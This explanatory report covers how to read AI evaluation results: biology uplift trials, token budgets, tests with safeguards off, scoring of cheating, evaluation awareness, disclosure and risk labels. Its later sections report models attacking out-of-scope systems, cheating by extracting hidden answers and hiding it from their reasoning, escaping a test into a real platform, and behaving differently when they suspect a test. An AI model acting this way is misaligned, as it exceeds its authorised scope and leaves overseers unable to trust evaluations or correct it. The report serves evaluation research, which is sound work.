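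The researchers recontacted participants in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The registered plan did not include the follow-up, though it used the same statistical models.

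During those months, the AI's advantage over humans on attitudes grew from 1.8 times to almost 5 times when measured as a ratio, but shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 when measured as a difference.

### From one conversation to a population

These figures are averages per conversation among people whom the researchers paid to take part. They are not estimates of how much AI could sway an election, which also depends on how many people would have such a conversation at all.

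If a campaign got 1% of voters to chat with the AI for 15 minutes, average agreement across the electorate would rise by about 0.13 points at first, and by 0.02 points once the effect had decayed to 1.9 points. If half of all voters did so, average agreement would rise by 6.5 points at first and by about 1 point after the decay. This difference in reach changes the result by a factor of 50, while replacing elite debaters with the AI changes it by a factor of about 1.6. Hackenburg and colleagues argue more generally that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence.

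The right comparison also depends on what the AI replaces. If it takes over conversations that canvassers would have had, the gain is the 5.9-point lead rather than the full 13 points. If rival campaigns both use it, some of the effects will cancel out. Agreeing with a proposal is also different from voting, just as giving away part of an unexpected £1 is different from donating part of one's salary every month.

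Other factors could increase an AI's influence, since it can hold a great many conversations at once and people may talk to it every day. We don't know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it, because the follow-up measured only how much of the effect remained from earlier conversations.

### What has to accompany an effect size

An effect size supports a claim such as "these people did this much better, on this measure, than people with that alternative". To make that claim, a reader needs the effect in raw units, its confidence interval and the comparison group. Adding a standardised effect is useful if the report also gives the standard deviation, so that the reader can convert between raw and standardised effects.

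The researchers also have to choose the main outcome in advance. With ten independent outcomes and a model that has no effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one outcome will be significant, and in a small study its effect will look impressively large. Registering the main outcome beforehand removes the temptation to build the report around whichever one was significant, but it doesn't fix a poor outcome measure or a small sample.

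*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing don't make sense for studies of uplift in dangerous capabilities, which should instead describe in detail how people's behaviour changes. The argument rests partly on the premise that nobody currently uses such studies to make a single yes-or-no decision. Observing ten people closely can show where a model helps them and where it misleads them, which an average can't. But Anthropic has compared the results of its uplift trials with numerical thresholds when deciding which protections a model needs, and that use requires estimates of the effect's size and uncertainty.

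## Why do some biology trials find large uplift and others none?

Two studies published in February 2026 examined whether language models help novices with biology, and their main results look contradictory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory and found no significant difference between those with models and those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices written questions and computer tasks, and reported that models made them 4.16 times more accurate.

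By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work.

### Nine completions among 153 people

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks together imitated reverse genetics (building a virus from a known genetic sequence) with harmless materials. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used a model.

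The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through three transfers (cell culture), assembling two small rings of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing virus particles. Four people with access to models completed all three tasks, as did five people without access.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
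| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Some of these percentages are calculated from the ratios and differences that Hong and colleagues published. By the same arithmetic, 14 people with models produced virus, compared with nine without, but only four of the 14 completed the whole sequence. Participants had to keep cells alive before they could try to produce virus, so most of the other ten probably failed at cloning.

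The models also seem to have helped people get further into the tasks. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the model group. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, reads its results as a positive trend. But 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps of a task form a chain, so an early lead shows up again at every later step.

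### What the interval excludes and what it leaves open

The models may have made a difference even though the result was not significant. The interval for the core tasks, 0.24 to 2.62, is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter, leaving it unchanged, or doubling it, but is hard to reconcile with a tripling.

The trial could easily have missed a doubling in the odds of completion. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of producing a significant result if models doubled the odds, and a 73% chance if models tripled them. With five completions in the control group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result, or 2.6 times the control group's rate.

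The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) predicted 12% and 27%. Both the team and the forecasters overestimated how often novices would succeed, with or without models.

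When completion rates are low, a trial can rule out a large difference between them without ruling out a large ratio. The interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points fewer completions with models to 6.9 points more, so it excludes the 21.6-point gain the team had planned for. But the planned rates also imply a completion rate with models 2.1 times the rate without them, and the data don't exclude that ratio.

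To claim that uplift is unimportant, researchers should say in advance how much would matter, then show that the whole interval around their estimate lies below that amount. If 6.6% of people completed the sequence with or without a model, a trial would need about 460 people per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the completion rate.

A trial can also miss uplift because nearly everyone succeeds. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, some using a Claude model and some using only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help. Anthropic considered the pilot inconclusive about uplift but took the result as a hint that tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words) may be less of an obstacle than many people think.

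That hint is weak, because the protocols were fairly basic and the groups were tiny. Even if all four people in a group had succeeded, the Wilson interval for their success rate would extend down to 51%. The pilot shows only that a handful of novices, including those without a model, could manage basic protocols.

### The 1.4-fold estimate

Nine completions provide little evidence, so Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to the results of all five tasks. This statistical model assumes that AI assistance has related effects on different tasks, so each task's result influences the estimates for the others.

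On a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI assistance multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies in that interval. The upper limit happens to match the one for the core tasks, but was calculated separately. The estimated probability that AI assistance helps at all is 85.5%.

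The 1.42 estimate describes one typical task, while the planned outcome was the completion of three particular tasks, so the estimate can't replace that outcome. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the observed ratio was 0.79, because results on the other tasks raised the estimate above 1. Letting the other tasks influence the estimate is reasonable if an AI model that helps with cell culture also tends to help with cloning. The participants' chat transcripts give some reason to doubt this, since the AI models gave usable instructions for cell culture but frequently suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning.

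Hong and colleagues also decided to pool the tasks after seeing how few people had completed the sequence, which created a risk of selecting a favourable result. They reduced that risk, but did not remove it, by choosing from four statistical models the one that best predicted data left out of the fit. The other three models gave similar pooled estimates.

Not every late change is suspect. Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success and replaced the planned significance test. They made both changes before they knew which participants had used models, so they couldn't have made them to favour either group.

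One result did reach statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). Among all 153 participants, the p-value was 0.059. The team didn't correct for testing several outcomes, and a Bonferroni correction for the main outcome and the four secondary ones would have required a p-value below 0.01. The result is still a good reason to test cell culture again.

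The trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times as likely to finish this laboratory sequence, though the models probably helped them get somewhat further.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

Zhang and colleagues tested two groups of novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, usually did one long computer task each, such as working with simulated laboratory equipment. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. Time limits ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours.

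The 4.16 is an odds ratio. The paper labels its interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval, and gives adjusted accuracies of about 5% without models and over 17% with them, so people with models were about three and a half times as accurate. Multiplying the odds at 5% (1 to 19) by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, whereas multiplying the accuracy itself would give 21%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats "4.16 times more accurate" without mentioning that the figure is an odds ratio.

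At a control accuracy of 5%, the interval corresponds to accuracies between 12% and 27% with models. The effect is large even at the lower end, where accuracy more than doubles, but people with models still got most answers wrong.

The ten people in the first group gave nearly 400 answers, going by the number of tasks and participants per task. These answers are much stronger evidence about those ten people than about novices in general. Some participants in the study also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they may have got more out of the models than a typical novice would.

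Novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. On a virology test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

On one set, Long-Form Virology, the models didn't help. Participants had to design genetic constructs for reverse genetics, and those without models scored 58.2%, while those with models scored 53.4%. Everyone received the scientific paper that describes the method, so they had to interpret it instead of searching the literature. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage. Only about 15 people did the task, and a mistake in the instructions meant that three of the ten grading criteria for one part didn't count, so the trial could have missed a real benefit here too.

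The study is good evidence that these participants answered hard biology questions much more accurately with mid-2025 models than with the internet alone.

### Where the gap comes from

Four of the 77 people with models completed the laboratory sequence. About 17 would have completed it if models had raised the odds of completion by a factor of 4.16. A rough test of the difference between the two studies' odds ratios gives p of about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

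The age of the models doesn't explain the gap, because both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The laboratory participants also had GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Safeguards don't explain it either. The laboratory study's models ran without safety classifiers, and 89.6% of participants with model access in the written study gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

The trials differ more in the outcomes they measure. Someone answering a written question can paste it into a model and submit the reply, and about 80% of Zhang and colleagues' participants with models asked for direct answers at least once. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the best model working alone scored 60.5% and people with models scored 42.2%, so they could have gained about 18 points by copying that model's answers. In the laboratory, participants had to act on the answers correctly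 over several days and succeed at three separate tasks. A model's help with two of the tasks would not have changed the main outcome for anyone who failed the third.

A low success rate doesn't by itself hide uplift, since the written study found uplift even though its controls were right only about 5% of the time. The studies differ in how many results they had to compare. The written study had hundreds of answers. The laboratory trial had almost three times as many people, but each contributed only one yes-or-no result to the main outcome, and only nine of those results were yes.

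The laboratory participants may also have used the models badly. They sent 23 prompts a day on average, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a picture can show a model things that a novice doesn't know how to describe. But heavier users did no better at cell culture, so using the models more may not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. By the end, people with models thought the models were less useful than they had at the start, while people without them had become more convinced that models would have helped.

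YouTube's popularity suggests that novices needed to see the techniques. But manual skill can't be the only obstacle, because more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Cloning was much harder because it required participants to analyse sequences and choose the right DNA fragments. People with models asked for materials sooner but were no better at asking for the correct ones.

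Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) analysed the trial's transcripts for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and for RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* infers from the two February studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. This is plausible, but some of the problems in the laboratory were with digital analysis.

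### From the laboratory to a real attempt

Before these results, Ho and Berg described two objections to the idea that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. One is that the work depends on physical skills that people learn only by doing. The other is that virology laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

The laboratory trial is relevant to the first objection but barely to the second, because participants received a working laboratory and its supplies. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into a complete project. Even doubling the completion rate with models would add few successes if few people could get a laboratory. Models might also help people obtain equipment, but the trial didn't test this.

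Ho and Berg also reply to both objections. They say that many people already have access to laboratories, and that expert virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other obstacles.

A real attacker may also have more time and determination than a trial participant, but more time might not increase uplift. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. In a longer trial, more of them might have finished the whole sequence, but the internet group might also have caught up.

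Newer models are a stronger reason to expect more uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, for example by recommending the right DNA fragments where a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong ones. If bad advice is why models didn't help with cloning, a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. Their reanalysis supports the claim that the advice has improved, but it had no new participants, so it doesn't show whether novices would ask for that advice and carry it out successfully.

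Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence concerns models more than a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* notes that rigorous long-term studies don't fit developers' release schedules, and proposes running them separately, ideally every six months. It adds that we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

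Forecasters expect only part of any laboratory uplift to carry over to the risk of an outbreak. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This judgement concerns models yet to be tested, because the 2025 results make a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models very unlikely on these tasks.

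## Which test conditions change a result while the model stays the same?

The two February biology studies gave novices different tasks, but a result can also change when the task stays the same. Evaluators may give the model more computing power, turn off its filters or score cheating differently, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is everything evaluators do to draw out a model's best performance, including prompts, tools, extra training and a larger computing budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how performance on hacking tasks changes with the budget, counted in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. It expresses ability as an 80% time horizon. A model's horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the horizon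 of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

The difference is so large because longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, a task that takes a human twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and the evaluator records an ordinary failure. No model completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An upper bound calculated from failures at 10 million tokens would hold only for that budget.

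A capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task, but a model that fails with one set of prompts, tools and token limits might succeed with another. Failures rule out a capability only if more effort by the evaluators would not have helped.

One sign of this is that a bigger budget no longer raises the score. On HealthBench, a test about health questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and the latest models scored higher still with over 100 million. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Once a score levels off, more tokens won't raise it, but better tools might. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points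 out that many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot answering a user's question. Those evaluations can't show what an agent with tools would achieve.

Small token budgets also distort comparisons between models, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every eight months on the smaller budget, they would double every five on the larger one. In March 2026, AISI wrote that extra budget had rarely changed results until recently, because many models' scores levelled off early. A low score on a small budget is therefore stronger evidence of limited ability in an older model than in a newer one.

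The result also depends on how evaluators use the tokens. One long attempt lets the model correct its mistakes. If evaluators instead run several short attempts and count any success, the score becomes a pass@k. Testing with a very large token budget shows what a well-funded attacker could get from the model, which may be more than an ordinary user would pay for.

### Safeguards on or off

In September 2026, AISI published results from its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, run with the model's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off. Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were supposed to carry out a security test in a simulation, within a defined scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside that scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol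 and zero for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people use.

These rates measure the model's behaviour without the product's safeguards. The rate in the product should be lower, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour, but the test doesn't measure how much lower. If the filters stopped 95% of the attacks, 1.5% of runs would still contain a completed attack. If they stopped half, about 15% would. Both filter rates are invented, and finding the real one would require a separate test with the filters on.

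If a test kept the filters on and they blocked every attack, evaluators would learn nothing about what the model does when filters fail or when a developer runs it without them. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some filters off, to find out what models can do and whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks.

Both percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If each model had 48 independent runs, an exact test gives p of about 0.006, so Astra's higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.24).

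The instructions and replies that a model receives are also test conditions. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some attacks, so the automated reply may have raised the attack rate. But unclear instructions weren't the whole cause, because Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI specified that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

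AISI's result seems to contradict OpenAI's system card for Astra. OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Both findings can be true, because a model can misbehave less often overall and more often in one situation. OpenAI's figure covers a large collection of its own coding tasks, while AISI looked for one kind of attack during security tests. OpenAI's comparison is closer to the intended use for a company that wants a coding assistant, and AISI's is closer for a company that wants an agent to test its network.

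### Scoring of cheating

A capability score is a lower bound only if the successes are genuine. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

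METR reports a 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that this is not how long the model can keep running. The estimate for Sol depends mostly on how METR treats the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
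|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in four and cheats in four. Its success rate is 20% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 33% if they drop the attempts that involved cheating, and 60% if they count cheating as success.

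The model's honest success rate must be between 20%, if it would have failed all four tasks without cheating, and 60%, if it could have solved them all honestly. Dropping the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is wrong if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it. In METR's case, dropping them also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time human work.

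METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. Disputing that conclusion therefore requires examining that trend and those scores, not just the horizon.

Undetected cheating inflates capability scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried it unprompted in some hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, the rates ran from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

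Asking the model is an unreliable check for cheating. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published figures, but can't guarantee this.

The evaluator's purpose should determine how to score cheating. A company that wants to know whether a model can write software should count a stolen answer as a failure. For an evaluator worried about hacking, a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown a relevant skill, though not the one the task was meant to measure.

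### Recognition of tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and it can distort a result in either direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual and look safer than it is, or hide its abilities and look less capable. If it believes nothing around it is real, it may also take risks that it would avoid in a live system and look more dangerous than it is.

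Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of sessions when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. If it suspects a test in 80% of the test sessions, evaluators will measure a rate of 2.8%. They could recover the 10% by counting only the sessions in which the model had no suspicion, but they would have to know which ones those are. The model's written reasoning may reveal its suspicion. But models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, so reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

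Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs of a simulation, which AISI names as the main limitation of its results. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, the institute concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt similar attacks outside a simulation. In July, OpenAI's agents did attack a real system when they broke out of an internal security evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But that incident doesn't establish how a model acts when it knows the target is real, because an agent in a test may mistake a real system for part of the exercise.

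Evaluators try to make their tests more realistic, as Anthropic did when it updated its automated auditing tool in *Petri 2.0* (2026). But a test is hard to disguise from an agent that can explore its surroundings. AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a closed environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator.

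Developers acknowledge that they can't fully measure evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". It also says that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company thinks. OpenAI's card for Astra says that evaluation awareness limits how far its alignment results generalise.

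Developers can test their monitoring more directly. Business Standard reports that OpenAI runs its monitors on recorded incidents as well as simulated ones. Recorded incidents avoid the problem of a model behaving well because it suspects a test, but they include only misbehaviour that somebody has already caught.

Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared with METR. METR found this somewhat reassuring and takes it as a sign that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models may have learned to evade detection. But unless some result can count in a model's favour, every finding becomes a cause for worry. For example, testers could train a model to misbehave and check whether the monitors still catch it. If they do, a falling rate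 of misbehaviour is more likely to be a real improvement.

### What a report has to disclose

Readers can't tell these conditions from a percentage alone, so they depend on the report to state them. Anthropic, NIST and a standard called STREAM have each proposed good practice for a different kind of evaluation.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers how a model responds to requests that could lead to harm, not specific capabilities. The company admits that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". It wants evaluators to start with a clearly defined question and to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic recommends reporting the statistical uncertainty and documenting the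 test configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations and failing a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This rule addresses the danger of gradual escalation, but it makes the score depend on the conversation's length. A model with an independent 99% chance of responding appropriately at each turn would pass about 90% of ten-turn conversations and 61% of fifty-turn ones. A report that uses this rule therefore has to give the number of turns.

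NIST's draft guidance deals with automated benchmarks. Reports on these should also state whether an interval is for benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy.

STREAM covers only the reporting of chemical and biological benchmark tests. It includes a template for developers, and outsiders can use its criteria to score a model report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found that each report included some useful details that the others lacked, so each developer could probably have disclosed more than it did.

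STREAM is the most practical of the three for an outsider who wants to hold a developer to account. But a developer can report a poor test in full, and Anthropic's advice is more useful for judging whether a test measures the right thing.

### A checklist, filled in

AISI's results from December 2026 suit a checklist because the institute disclosed many of its test conditions. AISI built "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no planted route of attack. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Most of the conditions in the table come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

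| What to look for | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion for success | Recovering the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's administrator | Narrower than a complete real attack |
| Safeguards | Off | Too high for the public product |
| Elicitation | Median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 per run, without human help | Lower bound on capability |
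| Attempts and tasks | 12 successes in 12 attempts at one network | Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for this network, no estimate for others |
| Realism | No security team, one Windows protection off, no recent security updates | Too high for a well-defended network |
| Errors and shortcuts | A router error let the model reach internal services from the start | Too high for an attack from outside |
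| Recognition of the test | The model succeeded every time | It can't have held back enough to lower the score |
| Independence | AISI built the test with the security company SpecterOps | The developer did not test its own model |

With its filters off and no defenders present, GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably take over this small network from a position inside it. AISI regards this as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It is a minimum for what the model can do under these conditions, but defenders or working filters could lower the success rate in real attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security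 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

OpenAI reports in its card that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol. It gives the number and kind of tasks, names the comparison model and discloses that the test was a simulation. By the same checklist, a reader also needs the number of flags, the monitor's error rate for each model, and how often each model suspected a simulation. If Astra recognised the simulation more often than Sol did, it may have received fewer flags partly because it behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested.

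### Details that should stay private

Publishing every detail of an evaluation can do harm. A rubric for grading bioweapon plans lists the steps such a plan needs, and a published jailbreak helps anyone who wants to misuse the model. Test questions also lose their value if developers train new models on them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, therefore recommends withholding details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the validity of a test. It also asks evaluators to document their methods, the model's configuration, and the uncertainty and limitations of their results.

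Some results are dangerous to publish. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, generally favours publishing high-level findings on biological risks, except those that confirm a specific new threat or a weakness that attackers could exploit. The exception is reasonable, but it means the public will see reassuring results more often than alarming ones. Developers can reduce this bias by stating that they have withheld a result and showing it to a government institute or another outside reviewer.

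Many details that readers need carry little or no such risk. Anthropic, for example, could have kept the rubric of its Opus 4 planning trial private and still published the range of possible scores, which outsiders needed to interpret the 5× threshold. Developers can also usually publish the number of participants, the token budget, the state of the filters and the grader's error rates without giving attackers much help.

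Confidentiality can also limit what outside evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it didn't change any conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk based on non-public information, so METR advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

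## What does a risk label such as "High" or "very low" assert?

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, and Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". "Critical" describes what Astra could do without safeguards, while "low" is a judgement about how much harm is likely with Anthropic's protections in place, so the two labels don't show that Astra is the more dangerous product.

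### Thresholds, protection levels and verdicts

Developers set capability thresholds in advance, each describing an ability that would call for stated protections. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework uses "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for those that could introduce "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". In cybersecurity, a model would count as Critical if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures.

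Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new kinds of weapon. Anthropic's test case for CB-2 is a well-resourced team that could use the model to design and deploy a new agent, but would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

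A protection level such as Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) describes the protections the company applies to a model. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, ASL-3 includes real-time filters, a search for widely available universal jailbreaks, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and controls against theft of the model. ASL-2 is less extensive and relies on refusal training and channels for reporting weaknesses. Even sound requirements don't guarantee that the protections are always on. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million contractor chats over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

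An overall verdict such as "very low" is a judgement about the risk that remains after protections, so the order of two dangers can be the reverse of what the capability thresholds suggest. In February, Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 because of its knowledge of known weapons, and judged that it could not yet help anyone make novel ones. Yet the company rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. Strong protections reduced the risk from known weapons. For novel weapons, which could do far more damage than COVID-19, the only protection Anthropic listed was continued monitoring of capabilities, and it called the threat inherently uncertain.

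### Reached, not reached, not ruled out, treated as reached

Headlines tend to report that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, but developers make four different statements about thresholds.

| Status | What the developer commits itself to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | The model has the capability | GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, 1 September 2026 |
| Not reached | The model lacks the capability | Claude Mythos 5.1, CB-2 |
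| Cannot be ruled out | The evidence doesn't settle the question | GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 |
| Treated as reached | The protections apply, whether or not the model has the capability | Claude Opus 4, ASL-3, May 2025 |

Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. It said it had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold for them, but could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. The evidence included the planning trial, in which the model's uplift came close to Anthropic's lower limit. It is therefore true that Opus 4 is an ASL-3 model, but Anthropic did not claim that it can help novices build biological weapons.

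OpenAI used the same approach in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology while conceding that it had no definitive evidence. A list of models that have "reached High" would therefore mix models found to have that level of capability with models treated as High as a precaution.

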